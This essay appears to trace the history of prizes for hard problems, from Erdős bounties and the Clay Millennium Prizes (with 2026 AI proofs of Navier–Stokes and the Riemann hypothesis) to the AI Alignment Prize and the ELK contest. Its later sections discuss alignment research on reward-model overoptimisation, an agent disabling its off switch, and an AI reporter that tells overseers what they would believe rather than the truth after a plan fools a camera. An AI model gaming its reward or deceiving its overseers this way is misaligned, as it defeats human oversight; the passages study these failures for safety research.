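Amateurs had already been using public models on easier problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* follows Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college. On Christmas Day 2025 they announced an AI solution to Problem 333, but learned within hours that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution that nobody could find in the literature. Bloom now receives papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and no human has read. Landau's students faced a similar burden. One remedy Landau lacked is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

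Even before AI, Erdős's sums were a rough guide to a problem's difficulty. Bloom says they often reasonably reflect how hard or interesting Erdős thought a problem was, but notes that he sometimes quoted different amounts for the same one. *AI领走埃尔德什100美元赏金* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that in July 2026 AI needed one page to answer a $100 question that a 44-page *Annals* paper of 1991 had left open. The unit distance problem, which carried half the reward Szemerédi received, went unsolved for eighty years, partly because specialists were trying to prove something false. Erdős was estimating how much effort a human specialist would need, and he could not allow for his own mistake about the answer.

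Computing cost is not a much better scale. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models up to $300 for each of 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen as especially difficult and interesting. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, resolved two (3 percent). At the full budget, that is $20,400 for two results, with no price for the other 66 conjectures. Epoch AI's results page for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that 17 of the 68, all open in August, had been solved by 29 October, many in a single OpenAI release, so a current expert's ranking was outdated in under three months.

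Some newer sponsors no longer try to grade problems by difficulty. Conjectures.io's catalogue *Open problems* (2026) lists bounties for proofs in Lean. It offers $6,720 for Erdős's conjecture about reciprocals, for which he had offered $5,000, and the same amount for settling whether every odd number above 1 is the sum of a power of 2 and a number with no repeated prime factor. Noga Alon, who solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

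## The Clay Millennium Prizes from 2000 to the AI proofs of 2026

The financier Landon Clay and the mathematician Arthur Jaffe founded the Clay Mathematics Institute in 1998. In Paris in May 2000, the institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, whereas Erdős had tried to match each reward to the problem's difficulty. The seven included the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids and the Poincaré conjecture about three-dimensional spaces.

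The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) restates the three purposes of the prizes: to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the deepest of them, and to recognise achievements of historic magnitude. These purposes do not include getting the problems solved. A problem can serve the first two while it remains unsolved, and the third is the purpose of a recognition prize.

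### From publication to payment

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated September 2018, set out a slow route to the money.

1. The solver publishes a complete solution in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. It must have named editors and expert referees, and appear in the database MathSciNet. The institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly.
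2. Mathematicians examine the solution for at least two years.
3. The institute decides whether the solution has achieved "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". It may consider the publications and conferences that discuss the solution, and any awards for it.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a special committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field.
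5. After the committee reports, the institute decides whether to pay, and whom.

Like the Wolfskehl prize, this leaves most of the checking to other mathematicians. The institute also gives "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier. It may mention the earlier work in the citation or include its author in the award.

The Clay Mathematics Institute pays nothing for partial progress, with one exception. For five of the seven problems, a counterexample can win the full prize if it effectively settles the question. If the problem survives once it is restated or a special case is excluded, the institute may instead pay a small award from other funds.

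The official descriptions state the mathematics precisely, but the institute has sole discretion over nearly everything else, including what counts as general acceptance. It keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years and does not have to explain its decisions. Khan's complaint that prize panels have no process for correcting errors applies only in part, because the institute may reconsider a refusal after another two-year wait if new information emerges.

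### Perelman and Hamilton's share

The institute has awarded only one of the seven prizes. The Poincaré conjecture concerns finite three-dimensional spaces without edges. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the conjecture holds that the space is a three-dimensional sphere, perhaps a distorted one. In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced a way of removing the distortion, called Ricci flow:

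*∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)*

Here *g* records distances within the space and *Ric(g)* measures its curvature. The equation tends to even out curvature, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. But parts of the space could pinch off before the whole became round. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman worked out how to control these pinches and cut them away.

Perelman began posting his proof online in 2002 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that he objected to the institute's decision to leave out Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. He also turned down the Fields Medal, one of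 the highest honours in mathematics.

The current rule on earlier insights would allow, but not oblige, the institute to include somebody in Hamilton's position. The case is also poor evidence that the $1 million induced the proof, because Hamilton began his programme 18 years before the offer and Perelman, who finished it, did not want the money.

### A famous problem with few people working on it

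By May 2026 the institute had been offering $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis for 26 years. Howlett (2026) found in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told him that nothing was happening and that he did not expect that to change. James Maynard, who had solved Erdős's $10,000 problem on prime gaps, said he had no good idea how to start.

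The entrant's inequality explains why the money made so little difference. If a specialist gives herself one chance in 100,000 of success, a $1 million prize has an expected value of $10, and a $100 million prize only $1,000. A sponsor cannot make up for the lack of a plausible approach by raising the reward.

Terence Tao views the prize problems more favorably. In Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*, he calls them "lighthouses" that attract people's efforts. This is compatible with Howlett's report, since a famous problem may draw people into a field without persuading them to work on the problem itself. But the Riemann hypothesis was already the most famous problem in number theory in 2000, so the prize can't have added much to its fame.

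### What OpenAI's agents proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes problem had more people working on it. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

*∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid with velocity *u*. The right side adds the effects of friction (which depends on the viscosity *ν*), differences in the pressure *p*, and any outside force *f*, such as the push of a propeller. A second equation, *∇ · u = 0*, means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point, called a singularity.

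Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Navier-Stokes problem, which awards the prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force acting on it stays smooth forever, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by its AI agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof establishes C and D by showing that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time.

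The two pairs of statements are not exact opposites, because only C and D allow an external force. OpenAI's result fully answers the official problem, but a fluid with no external force might still stay smooth forever. Anyone who considers the unforced case the real question may feel, as Weierstrass did about the first series for the three-body problem, that the written criterion missed part of what they wanted.

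Requiring the force to be smooth rules out an easy solution. Anybody can write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force needed to drive it. Usually that force also becomes infinite, and the singularity is just a result of it. A smooth force stays finite, so any singularity has to come from the fluid's own motion.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had found most of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they built a flow from an infinite sequence of layers that are each well behaved but together produce a singularity. By 2023 they had used such methods on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was not smooth.

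A simpler sum has the same defect. The waves sin(4*x*)/2, sin(16*x*)/4, sin(64*x*)/8 and so on are all smooth, but each is half as high and twice as steep as the one before, and their infinite sum is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. If the waves shrank much faster, the sum would be smooth. The layers in the fluid problem had to shrink fast enough for their sum to be smooth, yet stay strong enough to create the singularity, and the agents found a way to do both.

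About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also credits Fan Zheng with part of the strategy, and expresses concern that other mathematicians cannot use OpenAI's model.

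### Who should get the credit, and who paid

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had been using the same strategy with several companies' models. By 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations that had been checked in Lean. Buckmaster announced their results earlier than they had planned, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop". Lean played a major role in both projects, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

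OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its attempt. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started on 1 September, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have seen the work he and Alpöge had done on its models. OpenAI denies this in TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, and it accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge reached the Euler result first. The two sides also disagree about the announcement. According to Coin360, Buckmaster said that one of OpenAI's proposals was to leave out Alpöge's name, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that he had never asked for Alpöge to be removed from his own work.

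Outsiders cannot easily verify what OpenAI's agents saw. Even if the company's account is entirely accurate, the rumour was useful because it suggested that current models could solve the problem. Future entrants may hesitate to develop an unpublished idea on a potential rival's system.

The attempt cost more than the prize was worth. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million. The agents wrote roughly 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, across all the problems they attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens they used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. The company's real costs may be quite different, since the agents ran on an internal model.

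OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, so the money cannot explain its effort. The list of problems partly explains it, because the company tried its model on every Millennium Prize problem that was still open. Reputation mattered more than the cash, as it had for the manufacturers at the agricultural shows.

The rules do not provide for claims, so declining to claim the prize may not settle who receives it. The institute could wait for a refereed account of the proof and then decide whom to reward. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the money going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa under the rule on earlier insights. That would stretch the wording, which allows the institute to include an earlier contributor in an award but seems to assume there is a solver to pay as well. But it would partly answer the objection Perelman raised on Hamilton's behalf.

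### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on 20 November. Their announcement received little attention because Alpöge announced the same day that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

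The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …*

Mathematicians extend the function to the other complex numbers, apart from *s* = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to *x*, written *π(x)*, never strays far from a smooth estimate called *li(x)*:

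*|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π*

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. At one million, the formula allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes below one million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the actual error is about 130.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that just before the proof, the forecasting site Metaculus was still projecting a solution around 2035. He also quotes Alpöge's explanation of the method, which descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about curves. Stepanov limited the number of points on a curve by constructing a function with a repeated zero at each of them. For instance, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at every point allows at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so Claude proposed imitating one with a long chain of transformations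 called theta lifts. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge released the proof only as a Lean library of 17 million lines. He thought a prose version, which was more than 250,000 pages long, was too unreadable to post. He acknowledged he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics, and expected others to find far shorter arguments.

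Volunteers confirmed the proof the next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier theorem with the same name. Several proof-checking programs written in different languages then checked an exported copy of the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false result. The proof's logic has therefore been checked more thoroughly than that of almost any human proof, although nobody has read the whole proof.

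### The institute's words and the headlines

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Navier–Stokes announcement in September by writing that the problem had "apparently been settled". It hoped for "waves of new human understanding" and called its evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

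The word "required" is puzzling because the rules never mention understanding. They require general acceptance after "rigorous examination" by mathematicians. At the end of the statement, the institute writes that the principles behind the rules concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It may be describing how mathematicians normally come to accept a proof, or it may intend to treat understanding as a condition. The rules let it interpret them either way, but it has not announced any change to them.

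Some news outlets were more definite. The headline of AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) continues "until humans understand it". *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, links to another article whose headline says the institute refuses to pay until humans understand the proof. The institute wrote nothing about withholding money, and no payment is due yet. The two-year wait has not begun because there is no refereed publication, so even if a paper appeared in January 2027, the earliest possible award would be in January 2029.

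Under the written rules, a proof could conceivably win without anybody understanding all of it. The institute may relax its publication requirements, including expert refereeing, if specialists advise it that a published solution is probably correct. A successful Lean check is very strong evidence of correctness. There is also a precedent for accepting a proof that no single person has mastered. A reader of the number theorist Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of journal pages. But different specialists wrote and understood the parts of that proof, whereas much of Alpöge's had no human author.

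### Whether a checked but unread proof is enough

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that a proof nobody understands does not advance the subject in the same way. It also says that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the Lean checks have largely removed that doubt.

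De Toffoli and Duede make a more philosophical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and grasp, so that a reader can in principle check it herself without trusting anybody. Somebody who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of a Lean check has to trust the software. This is a weak argument about certainty. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on one another outside their own specialities and that ordinary proofs often contain small mistakes. The essay to which Weierstrass and Hermite gave King Oscar's prize contained a large mistake. The objection is stronger as an argument about insight, since a reader who learns only that the hypothesis is true gains no method to use elsewhere. Mathematicians reacted similarly to the Navier–Stokes proof. Two weeks after it was announced, Brumfiel (2026)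 reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that they were not learning much from it.

However, knowing that the hypothesis is true is already useful, whether or not anybody reads the proof's 17 million lines. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those results now hold without the "if".

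Persiflage also defends the decision to publish. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. He thinks a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which was impossible in the past. He compares Alpöge to somebody who has taken a book off a library shelf. Everyone can now try to read it, and he concludes that "the work on RH can begin".

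Persiflage has the stronger argument about publication, because withholding the proof would not have helped anyone understand it. Whether to award the prize is harder to decide. One of the institute's stated purposes for the prize is to recognize achievements of historic magnitude, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is plainly one. Another is to encourage people to spend years on deep problems, and the proof does much less for that purpose because Alpöge and Claude needed only about six weeks.

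If the institute makes understanding a condition, it will have to decide what counts as understanding. It might be enough for specialists to each understand one part of the proof, or a few people might need to follow all of it. Mathematicians might also understand a much shorter proof and never return to the original. Deciding when people have understood a proof of this size is close to a conceptual problem, unlike the Riemann hypothesis itself, where everyone knew what a proof had to establish.

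Mathematicians have already started explaining the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne explain it. The prize rules allow the institute to reward insights published before a solution, but not the work of explaining the solution afterwards.

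## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Unlike the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, it has no official description specifying exactly what a solver must prove. Nevertheless, in November 2017 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, offered $5,000 for work that advanced the understanding of alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, provided the money.

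The rules in Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) allowed technical, philosophical or strategic entries of any length, as long as they contained novel ideas about AI smarter than humans. Entrants had to publish their work online for the first time during the contest and submit a link. The organisers judged entries "subjectively", and Christiano had the final say. Like the Berlin Academy, they relied on a jury's discretion, but they did not require entrants to be anonymous.

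| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November–31 December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January–1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April–30 June 2018 | From 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July–31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

These payments add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000. The organisers paid more than their announced minimum in every round but the third.

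The organisers also used their discretion to reward parts of entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) gave John Maxwell $2,000 because they found the philosophical ideas around his proposal intriguing, though they said they weren't fans of the proposal overall. In round 2, Scott Garrabrant, who had won the first round, submitted four posts and said he ranked them in exactly the opposite order from LessWrong's voters. The organisers accepted all four as one entry and gave him $4,000, so they didn't have to choose between the two rankings.

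### Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy

Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. His winning post in round 1 concerned Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. He described four ways in which maximising a proxy, *U*, can fail to increase the goal it stands in for, *V*.

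- In the regressional case, *U* is *V* plus random noise, so choosing the highest *U* partly means choosing the luckiest noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, with averages of zero, the expected *V* is only half of *U*. The noisy jury in the first section has this problem.
- In the extremal case, the relationship breaks down at extreme values. Let *U* be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let *V* be the remainder when *U* is divided by 1,000. The two are equal everywhere except at 1,000, where *V* is zero, so maximising *U* gives the worst possible *V*.
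- In the causal case, *U* and *V* go together but *U* does not cause *V*. Basketball players tend to be tall, but practising basketball makes nobody taller.
- In the adversarial case, somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. A programmer whose employer rewards lines of code can write a script that produces thousands of useless ones.

Statisticians and economists already knew most of these effects under names such as the winner's curse and overfitting. Garrabrant had combined three of them in *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, which other posts had linked to by October 2017, before the prize existed. His entry added the causal case, the names, more examples and advice on limiting the damage, as he told the judges when he submitted it. He later wrote that about a fifth of it had been in his drafts folder for months, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize.

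David Manheim then worked with him on a more formal paper, which researchers still cite. The most substantial use is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models to please a proxy reward model, a network that scores answers, and measured the results with a second "gold" reward model that stood in for the true goal. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, roughly following

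*gold score = d(α − β log d)*

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Gao and colleagues connected *α* with regressional effects and *β* mostly with extremal ones. Under their assumptions about the noise, regressional effects alone could slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so the fall needed another explanation.

The taxonomy helped them interpret the curve, but they would have found the curve without it. They used the regressional and extremal cases, both of which were already in Garrabrant's earlier post. The causal case, which he added for the prize, would have looked much like the regressional one in their data, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one does not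 seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the four types to separate harmless drift from optimisation that actively searches for the gap between proxy and goal.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, also at MIRI, won money in each of the first three rounds. Her work draws on learning theory, the mathematics of how quickly a learner improves with experience. Learning theorists often try to prove limits on a learner's regret, which is the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned had it understood its environment from the start. These proofs usually assume that the learner can recover from mistakes. But an AI system that has to try an action to find out whether it is catastrophic may not get a second chance. Kosoy's round 1 entry addressed this by letting the agent hand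 decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid such actions.

Kosoy's essay in round 3 set out her whole research programme and took the first prize of $7,500. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised it for being much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject and for explaining why she was working on these problems. Kosoy later commented that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. The prize therefore paid for an explanation of research that was already under way.

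In September 2022 the organisation ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023. This was nearly as much as the AI Alignment Prize had paid out in all four rounds. The topics included a mathematical definition of intelligence and formal models of how a machine could learn someone's values. Four years on, a sponsor evidently still thought the agenda worth pursuing, though results by other researchers would be stronger evidence of its value.

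### Turner on side effects

Alexander Turner, a graduate student, worked on side effects. For example, a robot told to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention the vase. In round 3 Turner won $2,500 for two posts about whitelisting, which penalises an agent for any kind of change not on an approved list. One difficulty was "clinginess", meaning that such an agent might also try to stop people from making unlisted changes.

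Attainable utility preservation, which earned him a first prize in round 4, looks at what the agent is able to do instead of at changes to objects. In simplified form, the agent maximises

*task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|*

Each *Qᵢ* measures how well the agent could go on to achieve some other goal *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The formula penalises the agent both for breaking the vase, which makes it worse at any goal that requires an intact vase, and for disabling its own off switch, which makes it better at almost every goal. Nobody has to list vases or switches for this to work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a related penalty a few months earlier, based on which states of the world an agent could still reach. Turner's advance was to measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead.

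The prize probably did not start this line of work. Turner recalled that the core idea of whitelisting came to him within an hour of thinking about a well-known list of AI safety problems. He developed it for an application to a research centre and as his final project in a statistics course, spending perhaps five to ten hours a week on it. Criticism mattered more to the second post, which he wrote after Abram Demski of MIRI described clinginess as the most damning failure of whitelisting. In 2020 Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation reduced side effects in SafeLife, a set of puzzle worlds based on the Game of Life.

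### Embedded Agency

The other first prize in round 4 went to Demski and Garrabrant for a series of posts that became *Embedded Agency* (2019). Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like somebody playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can't be damaged by it. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than the world it has to understand, and it may need to reason about itself.

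This can cause trouble for a program that knows its own code. Suppose it must choose between $5 and $10. If it can prove that it will take the $5, then in ordinary logic every statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true, because the condition is false. These include "if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program could take the $5 for this reason, which makes the original proof correct.

Demski and Garrabrant did not discover most of these puzzles, which MIRI's researchers had worked on for years. Their series was new mainly in presenting the puzzles as consequences of one fact, that agents are part of their environment. Both already worked on such questions at MIRI, and there is no sign that they began the series for the prize. Researchers in the area still call this group of problems "embedded agency".

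The paper also reuses Garrabrant's earlier contest entries. It adopts the four types from his Goodhart taxonomy and begins its discussion of them from the claim that optimisation amplifies small differences between what people say they want and what they really want. Garrabrant had entered a post called *Optimization Amplifies* in round 3, but it did not win a prize.

### Paying for finished work

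Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the $5,000 first prize in round 2 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on possible sources of misalignment in agents that learn from rewards. The award started an argument about whether the prize should go to work that would have happened anyway. One reader saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way when the contest opened, if the aim was to stimulate new work.

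Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that he wanted people doing good alignment work to always have plenty of money. Paying only for work that the prize had caused would save him some money but do little for that goal. It would also push every winner to make it seem plausible that the prize had made a difference, which would be hard to check. Another reader added that if the prize was supposed to raise the prestige of useful work, people had to trust that usefulness decided who won.

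Christiano was right that a rule about additionality would invite exaggeration. But by his argument the contest was largely a recognition prize, and such a prize attracts new people only if they expect it to continue. The organisers announced each round separately and promised further prizes only if the current round went well. In round 3 they also accepted work published since 1 January, three and a half months before the round opened, so the prize was partly retroactive.

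### Why entries fell

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in January 2019, in their *Announcement* of the round 4 winners. They wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and they did not think it worth continuing in its current form. Readers offered several explanations for the slowdown, which we can partly test against the prize's figures.

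| Round | Entries per week | Money paid per entry | Share of money going to previous winners | Comments under the call for entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 4.7 | Under $375 | None | 78 |
| 2 | 3.4 | $405 | 40% | 68 |
| 3 | 1.1 (participants) | $833 (per participant) | 75% | 29 |
| 4 | 0.4 | $2,000 | 75% | 7 |

The steepest part of the fall may be partly an artefact of how the organisers counted. They counted entries in round 2 but participants in round 3, and several people had submitted three or four pieces each in round 2. Round 4 allowed only one entry per person, so with ten entries it had ten entrants, only two fewer than round 3. But entrants had more than twice as long to enter, because the organisers had lengthened the round to try to reverse the decline.

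Slepnev blamed novelty wearing off. The comment counts fit this explanation, but people often submitted entries as comments, so the comment and entry counts are not independent. The timing fits less well, because novelty should fade most after the first round, yet round 2 attracted nearly as many entries as round 1 and the large drop came afterwards. The first two rounds may also have used up a stock of half-finished ideas. Garrabrant had his draft, and another entrant in round 1 had been thinking about an idea for several months before the contest prompted him to write it down. Round 2 opened two weeks after round 1 closed, and round 3 opened two weeks after round 2 closed, which left little time to develop new ideas.

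A different explanation was that about 30 newcomers entered early and gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. This fits the timing better, because the organisers announced the award to Everitt and Hutter just as round 3 opened. It also fits the distribution of the money, since everyone who had not won before was competing in round 3 for what turned out to be $2,500. Several readers said they had stopped considering the prize for this reason, and one described it as a reward for the best recent work rather than an incentive to produce new work. But a handful of comments cannot show why the other entrants left, and nobody surveyed them.

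The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold while entries fell, so smaller payments cannot explain the decline. One reader argued that the decline should correct itself, since each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. Slepnev answered that prestige mattered more than money, and that a contest with fewer entries carries less prestige, which drives away more people. In the entrant's inequality, *p* was rising while *R* was falling. Entering also took a lot of work for the money. A LessWrong employee who decided against it thought a winning entry would take him about a month.

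Slepnev also said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. By their own accounts, Garrabrant and Kosoy already had their ideas, and the prize persuaded them to write them up. At least one amateur began putting real effort into alignment during round 2. He was confident that the money was not the reason, and guessed instead that the prize had shown him serious researchers wanted contributions from people like him.

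Some readers thought the money would do more good elsewhere. One thought AI safety camps, where newcomers work on research projects together, were significantly more effective, but gave no figures. Slepnev came to think that beginners needed gradual rewards, such as a flat subsidy for study and mentoring, more than they needed a competition. These are reasons for a funder to stop, but they do not explain why people stopped entering. Money was not the main constraint either. One participant in the discussion still thought the prize was a good use of money and said it mainly took up time, while Slepnev, who had suggested cancelling it, explained that it was "not fun to work on a project without growth".

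The best argument for continuing was that the experiment had been too short. If a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, a sponsor should expect to reward established researchers at first, until others see that the money is reliable and spend months preparing. The results cannot rule this out, because the contest lasted only 14 months and no entrant ever had more than five and a half months' notice of a deadline. One reader had missed the round 4 deadline and was already preparing an entry for round 5. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and asked people to remind him. Several did, but a later reader could not find the post.

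## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge, 2022

Paul Christiano had funded the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted almost any new idea about alignment. At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had since founded, offered prizes for work on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get an AI model to report what it knows even when people cannot check it. The center's researchers had published a long report on ELK in December 2021, so entrants could read which solutions the researchers had tried and rejected, and why.

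### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and traps, and a camera watches the diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each one by its predicted video. The system then chooses plans whose videos look good.

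Judging a plan by its predicted video fails if the plan fools the camera. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. The video still appears to show the diamond in place, so people approve the plan. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the photograph somewhere in its internal calculations. The trainers want to extract that information.

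They therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in the room, for instance, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

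| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera perfectly | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can supply reliable training answers only for situations like the first two, where the reporters agree. If people label some of those cases wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them.

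### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues searched for solutions by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however capable AI became, because they feared that one suited to existing systems might fail suddenly and leave little time to find another.

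In one round, the builder asks a human operator to run the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of only three others misses it. A reporter that imitates this observer would give wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100. That reporter passes every test the operator can devise, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

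The breaker must also describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A model that correctly predicts the consequences of a theft but denies that the theft happened would qualify. Keeping to such clear cases let the players mostly avoid arguing about what it means for a machine to know something.

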